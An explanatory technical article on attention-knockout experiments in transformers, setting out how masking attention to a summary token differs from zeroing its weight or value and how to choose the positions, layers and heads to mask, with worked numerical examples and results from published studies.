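# Masking attention to a summary token: how to test whether a transformer reads from it

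## What a summary token is and how other positions read it

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and predicts the next token. It keeps a separate internal state for every token, and one token's state can hold information about many others. For example, the state of a full stop may hold information about the sentence before it, and the state of the last token of a person's name may hold facts about that person. A summary token is a token whose state seems to hold information from earlier tokens. Those earlier tokens are its source tokens.

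Attention knockout tests whether later positions read from a summary token. The experimenter blocks attention from chosen positions to the summary token at chosen layers, reruns the model on the same text and compares the outputs. What this removes depends on how a transformer moves information between tokens.

### States, positions and layers

Each token occupies a position, numbered from the start of the text. The model first replaces the token with a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes the vectors at all positions through a stack of layers (32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). A layer has two parts, an attention module and after it a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which is a small feed-forward network. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so the state at a position is the original token vector plus everything the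 layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If hₜ is the state at position t on entering a layer, then the layer computes, apart from some rescaling:

uₜ = hₜ + Attention(h₁, …, hₜ)

new hₜ = uₜ + MLP(uₜ)

Other positions appear in the first line and nowhere in the second.

After the last layer, the model turns the state at a position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. The first token of an answer therefore comes from the final state at the last position of the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions about cause and effect, points out that no other state feeds that prediction directly. The output positions are the positions whose final states the model turns into answer tokens.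 For a three-token answer, they are the last prompt position and the positions of the first two answer tokens, since the state at the third would predict a fourth.

### Queries, keys, values and the causal mask

The attention module multiplies each state by learned matrices to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likens the query to a request, the key to an address and the value to the content stored there. To calculate how much position t takes from position j, the module computes the dot product of the query at t and the key at j. It then divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in each of the two vectors, because dot products grow with d. The result is the attention logit.

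A function called the softmax then converts the logits of one query into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Three keys with logits 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The module's result at t is the average of the value vectors under these weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the calculation for all positions at once. With the mask included, as in Zhao's version, it reads:

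softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, and the softmax works along each row. M is the causal mask, a table with one entry for each pair of query and key. The entry is 0 if the key is at or before the query's position, and −∞ if it is later. Since e to the power of −∞ is 0, no position gives any weight to a later one. Without the mask, a model in training could look up the token it has to predict.

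Because of the causal mask, a summary token's state can hold information only about the text up to and including its own position, and only later positions can read from it. For example, the state of a newline after an answer cannot contain information about a request that comes later in the prompt. Attention knockout uses the same method as the causal mask. The experimenter changes additional entries of M from 0 to −∞, and the other attention weights in the row rise because they must still sum to 1.

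An attention module runs several heads side by side, eight in the original transformer. Every head has its own matrices and so its own logits and weights, and the module adds up what the heads produce. An edge is the connection by which one position reads another in a given head of a given layer. What passes over the edge from position s to position t is

aₜₛ · Wₒ Wᵥ hₛ

Here aₜₛ is the attention weight, hₛ is the state at s on entering the layer, Wᵥ is the matrix that produces the value vector, and Wₒ is the matrix that turns the head's result into an update to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights, which determine where information comes from, are separable from the two matrices, which determine which part of the state is moved. The summary token's read side is the set of edges by which output positions read it, and its write side is the set of edges by which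 it reads its source tokens.

### Attention as the only connection between positions

The knockout test relies on attention being the only component of a transformer that moves information between positions. The feed-forward network described by Vaswani and colleagues acts on each position separately, as do the rescaling steps and the final conversion of states into token scores. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, and therefore no attention, which can predict the next token only from the current one. At best, it reproduces how often one token follows another.

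If the state at an output position depends on the state of a summary token, the information travelled along attention edges. The path may be a single edge, or it may run through intermediate positions, as when a token in between reads the summary token at layer 10 and the output position reads that token at layer 15. Each step needs a separate layer because a head reads the states from the start of its layer, and the causal mask allows only positions between the summary token and the output position to serve as intermediates. Cutting every edge from later positions to the summary token, in all heads and all layers, would remove it from the rest of the network's computation. Any smaller cut leaves paths open. When the model writes several tokens, information can also pass outside the network, because the token it picks at one output position becomes the input at the next and carries with it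 whatever influenced the choice.

Some current language models do not satisfy the premise. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) explains that Qwen3.5, Falcon-H1 and Jamba are hybrids, which combine attention with a recurrent block that carries a fixed-size state along the text. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data flow through applications built on language models, works out how a token affects later positions through one such block, Mamba2. The token writes into the carried state and also causes some of the earlier content to decay, and masking attention logits removes neither effect. The amount of decay does not depend on how much later positions read from the token.

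How much this matters probably depends on the kind of information. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* reports that models stopped following the language, persona or tone set by the context when they kept their attention cache but lost the recurrent state. Models that kept only the recurrent state failed completely at exact retrieval. Masking attention in a hybrid model is therefore a better test for facts looked up in the prompt than for instructions about style.

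### Trained and untrained summary tokens

Some summary tokens are created by training either the model or the token's own embedding. Gist tokens are extra tokens placed after a prompt. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, trained models with a mask that let later tokens read the gist tokens but not the prompt before them, so the prompt's content had to go into the gist tokens. A compression embedding is a single input vector that an optimiser adjusts, with the model's weights frozen, until the model reproduces a given text from it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, fitted 1,438 tokens on average into one such vector for Llama-3.1-8B. Separators are punctuation marks and line breaks. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SepLLM*, trained models in which each token can read only the separators, the first few tokens of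 the text and the nearest tokens, so that each separator stands for the segment before it.

Other summary tokens are ordinary tokens that a model came to use this way without anyone intending it. One is the last token of a name. Mor Geva and colleagues found in 2023 that models recalling a fact about a subject collect its attributes at that token in early layers and retrieve them from there later. Another is the newline after an answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B forms a signal of its confidence in an answer at the newline directly after it. The model uses this signal when the prompt goes on to ask for a confidence rating.

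The two groups differ in what else the output positions can read. When a gist model runs under its training mask, output positions can't attend to the original prompt, so all information about it has to come through the gist tokens. With an ordinary newline, an output position could still read the tokens of the answer directly and ignore the newline. Evidence that any position reads the summary token is therefore especially necessary when the token is untrained, and the two kinds of evidence that are easiest to collect are weak.

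### What attention weights leave open

The first is the attention weight itself, which most software can return at no extra cost. If the output positions give the newline a weight of 0.5, it is tempting to conclude that they depend on it. But the weight is only one factor in what passes over the edge. A token with weight 0.6 whose value vector has length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the average, while a token with weight 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.2. Even a large contribution can point in a direction that no later layer responds to. *Contribution Weights* (2026) takes the geometry of the value vectors into account and finds that the first token of a text, which typically receives a great deal of attention, contributes very little to the output of the attention module. (Such a token is an attention sink.)

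Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the debate over this to two 2019 papers. Jain and Wallace constructed attention patterns very different from the ones a model had learned and got the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes did great damage.

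Newer work finds the mismatch in both directions. In experiments by Tarasov and colleagues, the compression embedding drew 20 to 60 per cent of the attention in some layers, but masking it in the layers where it drew most did not appreciably change the reconstruction of the text or the accuracy on a separate benchmark. Masking it in the earliest layers sharply reduced reconstruction. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports the opposite kind of error for a transformer trained on sequences of number-theoretic coefficients. The test was activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see what it carries. The position for the prime 31 had the largest effect but received a weight below 0.01 in the attention head examined. The position for 11 was among the most attended, but its effect was not among the ten largest.

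This also bears on separators. Chen and colleagues observed that ordinary models attend heavily to punctuation, and took this as a sign that the information in a segment is condensed there. The observation alone doesn't establish that, because a model could also attend to punctuation when no other token is more useful. Their case for the claim depends on what happened when they masked other tokens.

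### Information that is present and information that is used

The second kind of easily obtained evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the states at a position. If a probe can predict from the newline's state whether the answer was right, then that state contains information about correctness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that probing tests what information can be decoded from a representation. Probing does not show whether the model uses that information.

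There is no attention after the last layer, so nothing in the model can read the final state of a prompt token that is not an output position. A probe might still recover the answer from that state without error, even though the model cannot use it there.

Less extreme cases are common. Networks pick up properties that don't help with their task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on data in which a linguistic property was random noise with respect to the task, and probes still recovered it well above chance. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence from the token just after the newline, although steering or patching the state there did not change the model's stated confidence. A model can even fail to use information it needs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model chose the wrong candidate, and on one task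 a probe on the final layer picked the right one 74 per cent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. Their probe reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judges statements true or false. They split the model's state into features and removed different sets of them. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13 per cent of the verdicts, and removing larger sets of these flipped up to 27 per cent. Removing 16 features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. What a probe picks up therefore has some bearing on behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how much.

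A failed probe is no more reliable as evidence than a successful one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer tokens, yet patching those tokens changed the prediction. In the final layer, the object tokens encoded the count well but no longer affected the prediction.

### The question a mask answers

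Both kinds of evidence come from observing a model without intervening. Masking changes the run and tests something narrower, whether the output depends on a particular edge at particular layers. The output is whatever the experimenter chooses to measure, such as the score of the original answer. The edge leads from particular positions to the summary token, so the test does not cover information the token may pass on through other positions. The layers must be specified because the summary token's state changes from one layer to the next, and output positions may read it in some layers and not in others. For the newline in Gemma 3 27B, the test is whether the model would state a different confidence if the last position of the prompt could not read the newline in, say, a dozen layers around the middle of the network.

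## What masking an attention logit changes, and how zeroing the weight or the value differs

Masking the summary token's logit also raises the other weights in the row, so the head returns a different average over fewer value vectors. If the model's answer then gets worse, the model may have lost information it was reading from the summary token or taken in too much from the other tokens. Setting the token's weight or value vector to zero removes its contribution without changing the other weights, but usually makes the head's output smaller. The methods sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same token.

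### The effect on one head

Take a single query in a single head. Let ℓⱼ be its logit for key j, and let Z be the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over all keys, so that the weight on key j is aⱼ = exp(ℓⱼ) / Z. Call the summary token s. Setting its logit to −∞ turns exp(ℓₛ) into 0. That term made up a share aₛ of the sum, so the sum shrinks from Z to (1 − aₛ)Z. The other numerators keep their values, and each of the other weights becomes

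aⱼ / (1 − aₛ)

This rise is the renormalisation. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for a set of blocked tokens, which applies when several gist tokens together serve as the summary. Here aₛ is the total weight of the set, and the remaining keys together gain exactly the weight that the blocked keys lose.

The head's output is o = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector at key j. Masking removes the term aₛvₛ and scales up the rest, which gives (o − aₛvₛ) / (1 − aₛ). The output therefore moves by

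aₛ(o − vₛ) / (1 − aₛ)

The three keys with logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example have weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first key belongs to the summary token, masking it raises the other two weights to 0.731 and 0.269, about three times their original values. If the value vectors have single entries of 4, 1 and 0, masking reduces the output from 2.906 to 0.731. Zeroing the summary token's weight without renormalising would reduce it to 0.245.

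The division by 1 − aₛ might suggest that the output can move without limit as aₛ approaches 1. It cannot, because in that case o is already close to vₛ. A second way of writing the change makes this plain. Let r be the average of the other value vectors under their new weights, which is also the head's output after masking. The change is then

aₛ(r − vₛ)

So masking has the same effect on this row as keeping every weight and replacing vₛ with r. The size of the effect depends on how far vₛ is from r, the weighted average of the other tokens' values. If they are equal, masking doesn't change the head's output, however much attention the summary token receives. Masking a token whose value vector is zero can change the output a lot, even though the token adds nothing to it. If the first value in the example were 0 instead of 4, masking would raise the output from 0.245 to 0.731.

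Masking can move the output in the opposite direction from zeroing. In the original example, the second key has a value of 1 and adds 0.245 to the output. Zeroing its weight lowers the output from 2.906 to 2.661, but masking it raises the output to 3.523, because most of its weight goes to the first key, whose value is 4.

The same two effects show up in whatever score the experimenter measures. Let gₖ be the rate at which the score rises with the weight on key k. To a first approximation, according to Wahba and colleagues, masking lowers the score by

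aₛgₛ − [aₛ / (1 − aₛ)] Σ aₖgₖ

with the sum running over the remaining keys. The first term is the loss of what the summary token contributed. The second is the effect of giving its weight to the other keys. If the score is simply the head's output, the terms in the example are 2.661 and 0.486, and the drop is 2.175.

Wahba and colleagues checked the approximation on six vision-language models. They blocked one head at a time from attending to the image tokens that supported a given word, and measured the word's score from the state directly after that head's layer. The predicted and measured drops in score ranked the heads almost identically, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.999 in every model. That result covers only the head's own layer. When they instead ranked heads by the drop in the word's final log-probability, heatmaps built from the top heads scored 7.8 to 16.1 points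 lower on overlap with the objects' outlines. An edge's effect on its own layer can evidently differ a good deal from its effect on the answer.

### What stays the same and what does not

Suppose the experimenter masks only the edges from the output positions to the summary token, beginning at layer 10. Every position enters layer 10 in the same state as in the normal run, so all queries, keys and values at that layer are unchanged, as are all the logits except the masked ones. At that layer, attention weights change only for the output positions. Their remaining weights grow by a common factor, so a key that had twice the weight of another still has twice its weight.

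At later layers, the intervention still doesn't change positions before the first output position, because the causal mask prevents them from reading any output position. The summary token reads its source tokens as usual, and its state, key and value stay exactly the same in every layer, as do those of the source tokens and the rest of the earlier prompt.

The output positions do change. Masking at layer 10 gives that layer's MLP a different input, so at layer 11 the output position has a different query and different logits for every key. If the mask also covers layer 11, it removes the weight that this altered query would have given to the summary token, which may be more or less than in the normal run. Adding up the summary token's contributions from a normal run therefore can't predict the effect of masking a dozen layers. When the answer has several tokens, later output positions also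 read altered keys and values from earlier ones.

Papers often describe the intervention as leaving everything else untouched. Tarasov and colleagues write that masking the compression embedding at chosen layers leaves "all other computation intact". *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of how irrelevant images mislead vision-language models, similarly states that "all other attention connections remain unchanged".

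These descriptions are accurate about what the experimenter edits, but not about how much passes over the remaining edges. The model's parameters stay the same and every other edge stays open, but masking increases a masked query's other attention weights. If the query gave the compression embedding 20 per cent of its attention, masking multiplies those weights by 1.25. If it gave 60 per cent, masking multiplies them by 2.5.

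How much else changes also depends on which queries the mask covers. In one condition, *Back to the Question* stops every position after the last image, including the question and the answer-format instructions, from attending to the distracting images. This changes the states of the question tokens, so at later layers the output position reads different keys and values from them, even though those edges are not masked. It would be more exact to say that a read-side mask leaves all other edges open, and that at the first masked layer they keep their content and relative weights.

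### Setting the weight or the value to zero

The experimenter can also let the softmax run normally and set the summary token's weight to zero afterwards. The other weights keep their values, so the row sums to 1 − aₛ and the head's output loses only aₛvₛ. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose this method in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* so that a failure could not come from increased attention to other tokens. They add that the other weights stay unchanged only "at that operation", since the next layer receives a different state and calculates new weights.

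Masking an attention logit can strengthen a head's signal for a wrong answer. Suppose a head copies names, and gives 0.90 of its weight to the right name, 0.08 to a wrong one and 0.02 to everything else. Masking the right name raises the weight on the wrong one to 0.80. The head then passes on the wrong name almost as strongly as it had passed on the right one, and the model may well answer with it. Zeroing the right name's weight also removes that name from the head's output, but leaves the wrong name's weight at 0.08.

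Value zeroing keeps all the attention weights, including the summary token's own, and sets vₛ to zero. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced it to measure how much one token draws on another. The method zeroes token j's value in all heads when computing the layer's output for token i, then takes the cosine distance between that output and the normal one. The paper's argument for value zeroing is that deleting a token from the layer's input also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights, so the two outputs would come from different attention patterns. Masking changes the attention weights too, so anyone who wants to keep the attention pattern fixed has the same reason to avoid it.

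The paper tested the measure mainly on BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, using sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the hidden word is "do", and its form depends on the plural "pictures". Value zeroing identified the determining word better than the other methods across all layers, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. This shows that value zeroing can find a token the model reads from, but the comparison did not include masking, so it does not show whether masking would have done as well.

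For a single query, zeroing the summary token's attention weight has the same effect as zeroing its value vector, because the head sums the products of weights and values, and the token's product is zero either way. Zeroing a weight affects only one query in one head, but every query that attends to the summary token uses the same value vector. Zeroing that vector therefore removes it for later prompt tokens as well as the output positions. It also changes the summary token's own state from that layer on, because the token normally attends to itself.

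In many recent models, several heads also share one set of keys and values. Qwen3-8B, for instance, has 32 query heads sharing 8 such sets, so overwriting one stored value affects four heads. To match a read-side mask, the experimenter has to zero the value only for the rows of the output positions, as *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* does for its token i, or zero the weights instead.

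Each of these methods is equivalent to replacing vₛ with another vector c while keeping the weights fixed, which changes the head's output by aₛ(c − vₛ). For weight zeroing and value zeroing, c is 0, and for masking, c is r. The outputs in the table come from the example with values 4, 1 and 0, and the row for the mean assumes that the summary token's value averages 2 over many prompts.

| Intervention in one query row | Weight on the summary token | Other weights | Vector in place of vₛ | Output |
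|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | as before | vₛ = 4 | 2.906 |
| Mask the logit | 0 | divided by 1 − aₛ | r = 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Zero the weight after the softmax | 0 | as before | 0 | 0.245 |
| Zero the value | 0.665 | as before | 0 | 0.245 |
| Replace the value with its mean | 0.665 | as before | 2 | 1.575 |
| Replace the value with an optimised constant c | 0.665 | as before | c | 0.245 + 0.665c |

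In a given row, masking outputs r and zeroing outputs (1 − aₛ)r, so they differ by aₛr, which is 0.486 in the table. This difference is the second term of the approximation above, the effect of the redistributed attention. An experimenter can calculate it for every head from the attention weights and values of a normal run, and so predict where the choice of method will matter at the first masked layer.

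The main argument for masking is that the head still returns a proper average. In training, the weights in every row summed to 1, and later layers learned to work with the resulting outputs. No row summed to 0.335, as the one in the example does after zeroing. Some models, such as BERT, also add a constant vector b to every value. When the weights sum to 1, the head's output contains b exactly once. Masking preserves this, but zeroing leaves only (1 − aₛ)b, which removes part of a constant unrelated to the summary token.

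Although r is a proper average, it may be unlike anything the head has produced on ordinary text. If a query gave 0.99 of its weight to the summary token, r is an average over the other keys, whose weights totaled only 0.01 before masking scaled them up a hundredfold.

### Replacing the value with a mean or an optimised constant

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a value vector, since nothing in training makes it mean "no information". Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which replacing part of a model's computation can harm its output. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later layers needed. The replacement itself can also cause harm, which they call spoofing. It can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with the remaining information and produce states that never occurred in training. An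 estimate of what a component contributes should measure only deletion, and spoofing inflates it.

Their remedy is to replace a component's output with the constant vector that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over a set of inputs. They search for this vector by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output. No replacement that ignores the input can do better than the best constant, even if it is drawn at random, because its expected performance is an average over the constants that might be drawn.

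They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They replaced the outputs of attention heads and MLPs one at a time. For the median component, the optimised constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 17.7 per cent as much as the output from another randomly chosen sentence, and 33.0 per cent as much as the mean. By this measure, about nine tenths of the damage in a zeroing experiment comes from using zero as the replacement. These figures are for whole components, though, and the share may be quite different for a single value vector in one row, which is a much smaller part of the computation.

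For a summary token, the mean would be the average of its value vectors over many prompts, taken separately for each layer and head. Replacing the value with this mean keeps what the vectors have in common and removes what distinguishes one prompt from another. For example, Kumaran and colleagues located a signal of Gemma 3 27B's confidence at the newline after its answer. If the mean replaced the value there, the output position would still receive whatever a newline after an answer normally supplies, but nothing about how confident the model was in this particular answer. This is often closer to what the experimenter wants to test. However, finding the mean requires a set of comparable prompts, and finding an optimised constant also requires an optimisation for every set of edges tested.

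Unlike a mean or an optimised constant, the vector r that masking substitutes contains information about the particular prompt, because it consists of the values of other tokens in that prompt. Masking can therefore spoof, as in the example of the two names. It can also hide a deletion if the other tokens hold the same information as the summary token and the head reads more of it from them once their weights have risen.

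### When masking and zeroing agree

Masking and zeroing have nearly the same effect on a head when r is small. This will be common in language models, because many heads give much of their attention to a sink whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to a sink with value 0, 0.3 to a summary token with value 4 and 0.1 to a token with value 1. Its output is 1.3. Masking the summary token changes the output to 0.143, and zeroing its weight changes it to 0.1. The two results are close because masking moves most of the freed attention to the sink, which adds nothing to the output.

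*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocks every key except the first token and the query's own token, so that the removed attention can go to the sink. This is meant to keep the model working in a reasonable range. The row still sums to 1, as with any mask, but if the first token's value vector is small, very little of what the head now reads comes from tokens it previously ignored. Because the method blocks all the other keys together, it can show whether a head matters at a position but can't isolate the effect of reading from a summary token.

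Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, intervened on both logits and values in models that generate images from text. Their logit intervention has degrees. They add log η to the logit, with η between 0 and 1, which multiplies exp(ℓₛ) by η before the softmax renormalises the row. The token's weight becomes

ηaₛ / (1 − aₛ + ηaₛ)

and the other weights keep their ratios to one another. At η = 0 this is a full mask. The weight does not fall in proportion to η when the token dominates the row. In the example with weight 0.665, η = 0.5 leaves a weight of 0.498, and even η = 0.1 leaves 0.166. An experimenter who weakens a dominant token only moderately should therefore expect a moderate effect at most.

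Wu and Summa also replaced the token's value with zero, with the mean over the tokens, or with a mixture of the original and the mean. Neither masking the token nor replacing its value changed how well the images matched the text, at any strength. This is weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable, because no intervention had a measurable effect, although agreement between methods does make it less likely that a result depends on the method. In their check of the full mask, a token's share of the attention fell from about 4.4 per cent to zero. With so small a share, both interventions change a head's output only a little.

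### Masking and value zeroing in a robot policy

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, applied masking and value zeroing to the same token and measured the effect both in the attention module and at the end of the computation. Their model, π0.5, controls a robot. It receives camera images and a written instruction and produces a chunk of 50 actions by refining random noise in ten steps. The part that produces the actions has 18 layers and reads a prefix of image and language tokens, the first of which marks the start of the sequence.

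That marker is an attention sink. In 12 of the 18 layers it received more attention than the image tokens or the language tokens. At layer 1 (counting from 0) it received 78 per cent of the attention, while its value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with median lengths of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens.

Zheng and colleagues ran the model from 15 initial states in simulated kitchens. They paired each altered run with an unaltered one that had the same observation and starting noise, then calculated the root-mean-square difference between the two final action chunks. In a third condition, they replaced the marker's value with its value from another observation. They also had the robot attempt five tasks, such as closing a fridge, 50 times each. Without any intervention, it succeeded in 107 of the 250 attempts.

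| Intervention on the marker | Median change in the final actions | Mean change | Successes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the logit | 0.036 | 0.051 | 116 |
| Zero the value | 0.238 | 0.238 | 140 |
| Use the value from another observation | 0.003 | 0.006 | 107 |

For comparison, two unaltered runs that start from different noise differ by about 0.33. Value zeroing came fairly close to that difference, and its median effect was more than six times as large as masking's.

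Masking disturbed the attention module nearly twice as much as value zeroing did. Zheng and colleagues calculated how each intervention changes the module's output when the queries, keys and values are those of the unaltered run. The change had an average length of 5.67 for masking and 2.96 for value zeroing. Value zeroing subtracts the marker's contribution. Masking also adds the increased contributions of the other tokens, and these did not make up for the marker's missing contribution. The calculation leaves out queries for which some head gave the marker more than 99.99 per cent of its weight. That kept 97.2 per cent of the queries overall, but only about half at layer 1, where the marker received most attention.

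The formulas for a single head make the result inside the module unsurprising. Value zeroing changes the output by −aₛvₛ, which is small when vₛ is small. Masking changes it by aₛ(r − vₛ), where r is an average of image, language and action values, most of them much larger than the marker's. The formulas don't explain why value zeroing, the smaller disturbance, had the larger effect on the actions. In the third condition, swapping in the marker's value from another observation changed almost nothing, so the value seems to work as a constant that is much the same for every input and that later computation relies on. But masking also removes this constant. Perhaps the term that masking adds, aₛr, lies mostly in directions that later layers ignore, though the measurements don't show whether it does.

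The choice of method also affected the practical conclusion. Zeroing the marker's value raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.0 to 19.4), and by 6.0 points in a second run. On its own, this result would suggest that the robot does better without the marker, though Zheng and colleagues could not explain the improvement. Masking the marker raised the success rate by 3.6 points (interval −1.5 to 8.7), which is compatible with no effect. Masking alone would therefore have given no clear sign that the marker mattered to the robot's success.

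Zheng and colleagues also edited the first and last action tokens, whose value vectors were of average length, and there the two methods gave similar results. Together these tokens received 5.4 per cent of the attention that went to action tokens. Masking them changed the success rate by 3.2 points and zeroing their values changed it by 2.8 points. Neither change was distinguishable from zero.

The experiment shows that the size of the disturbance in the attention module is a poor guide to the effect on the output. It does not show that masking is generally the gentler method, because it covers one version of one robot model and the marker isn't a summary token. Masking and zeroing may give different results when a token has a high attention weight and a short value vector. For a summary token like this, the masking experiment is worth repeating with the value set to its mean in the same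 rows and layers. If the answer changes in the same way, the redistribution of attention is unlikely to be the cause.

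## Choosing the positions, layers and heads to mask

An attention knockout blocks attention from chosen query positions to chosen key positions, in chosen layers and heads. If the mask covers too little, the test can miss a real effect because the output positions can still read the summary token at another layer or through another head. Masking too much does more general damage and makes it harder to tell where the reading takes place.

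### The first attention-knockout experiment

Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how models recall facts. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next token should be "Apple". They used only sentences that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

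"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" masked attention in every head from the last position to either the tokens of the subject ("Beats Music") or the tokens outside it, which express the relation. For each layer, it masked a window of layers around that layer (9 of GPT-2's 48 layers or 5 of GPT-J's 28) and measured how much the probability of the correct token changed.

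Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered this probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect at earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position takes in the relation before the subject. Their figures include some damage from blocking the first token of the text, which has an effect whatever that token is.

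### Query positions

Masking the row of the last prompt position is enough when the experimenter scores only the first answer token. This suits yes-or-no answers, multiple-choice letters and longer answers whose first token is enough to identify them. Geva and colleagues needed only this one query position because they scored a single token, accepting "Wash" as the start of "Washington", for instance.

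If an answer has more than one token, the model can still read the summary token from any output position that the mask leaves out. Suppose a model outputs its confidence as "85" in two tokens, "8" and "5". If the mask covers only the last prompt position, the model can still read the summary token from the position of the "8" and use it to predict the "5".

Leaving the last prompt position out of the mask instead is no better, because the position of the "8" can then get the information from that position at a later layer. If the answer has several tokens, the experimenter should mask every output position, starting with the last prompt position, and extend the mask to each new token as the model generates it.

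Masking one row of a longer answer makes sense if the aim is to find out which position reads from the summary token. In the answer "The capital is Paris", the position of "is" predicts "Paris", while the last prompt position predicts only "The", so masking the last prompt position alone would show little about how the model chose the city. The experimenter can supply the original answer, mask one output position at a time and record the score of "Paris" each time.

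The queries can be positions other than the output. On the write side, the query is the summary token itself. The choice of queries can greatly change the result. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to caption images that came with a misleading text, and blocked attention to the image in layers 14 to 16. Caption quality stayed at 20.0 on METEOR, a score that compares captions with reference captions, when they blocked attention from the generated tokens, but fell to 2.3 when they blocked it from the instruction tokens.

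The instruction tokens apparently act as summary tokens, gathering information from the image that the generated tokens then read. Someone who had blocked only the generated tokens from attending to the image might have concluded that no important information leaves the image at these layers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the read side, using a task where the image and the text support different answers and the instruction specifies which source to follow. When they blocked the generated tokens from attending to the instruction in the deeper layers, the model followed the instruction far less often. Blocking their attention to the image or the text made almost no difference. The read-side result is harder to interpret than the write-side one because the mask hides both the instruction and the information gathered at the instruction tokens.

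Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, masked attention to the image in models that control robots, separately for the prompt tokens and the action tokens. One of the models, OpenVLA, reads image tokens, then a text prompt, and then writes its actions as tokens. Its success rate on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks, fell from 75.5 to 44.0 per cent when the action tokens could not read the image at any layer. It fell to zero when the prompt tokens could not read the image but the action tokens could. The prompt tokens evidently pass on information about the image that the action tokens cannot replace by reading the image themselves.

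The effect of one mask can depend on which other masks are applied. For π0.5, the robot model from the previous section, Shi and colleagues first prevented the image and language tokens from reading each other. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, success fell from 93.5 per cent to zero. When they also stopped the action tokens from reading the text, success rose to 71.5 per cent. Perhaps the first mask left the text tokens in misleading states, and the second kept those states from affecting the actions. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the second mask lowered success further. A write-side mask alters the summary token, which later positions still read, so some of the mask's effect may come from the token's altered contents.

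### Key positions

For a gist token or a compression embedding, the key position is known in advance. In ordinary text, the experimenter may suspect that a phrase contains a summary token without knowing which token it is. Geva and colleagues expected the subject's last token to matter most, since it is the only subject token that can attend to the whole name. They tested this in GPT-2 by masking all but one of the subject's tokens. The probability of the right answer typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent when the last token was masked, and usually did not fall much when it was the one left unmasked.

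A second measurement gives a rough estimate of the last subject token's share of the effect. Geva and colleagues converted what the attention modules add at the last position into token scores, and counted how often the model's answer scored highest in at least one layer. In GPT-2 this happened for 68.2 per cent of the sentences. Blocking attention to the whole subject reduced this to 30.2 per cent, and blocking attention to only its last token reduced it to 37.7 per cent, so the last token accounted for about 80 per cent of the effect. In GPT-J its share was about 73 per cent.

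Masking only the suspected token tests whether reading it is necessary, and masking the rest of its group tests whether it is sufficient without the others. Both tests are worth running because, if two tokens hold the same information, masking either alone may change nothing, and only the second kind of mask will show that each is sufficient.

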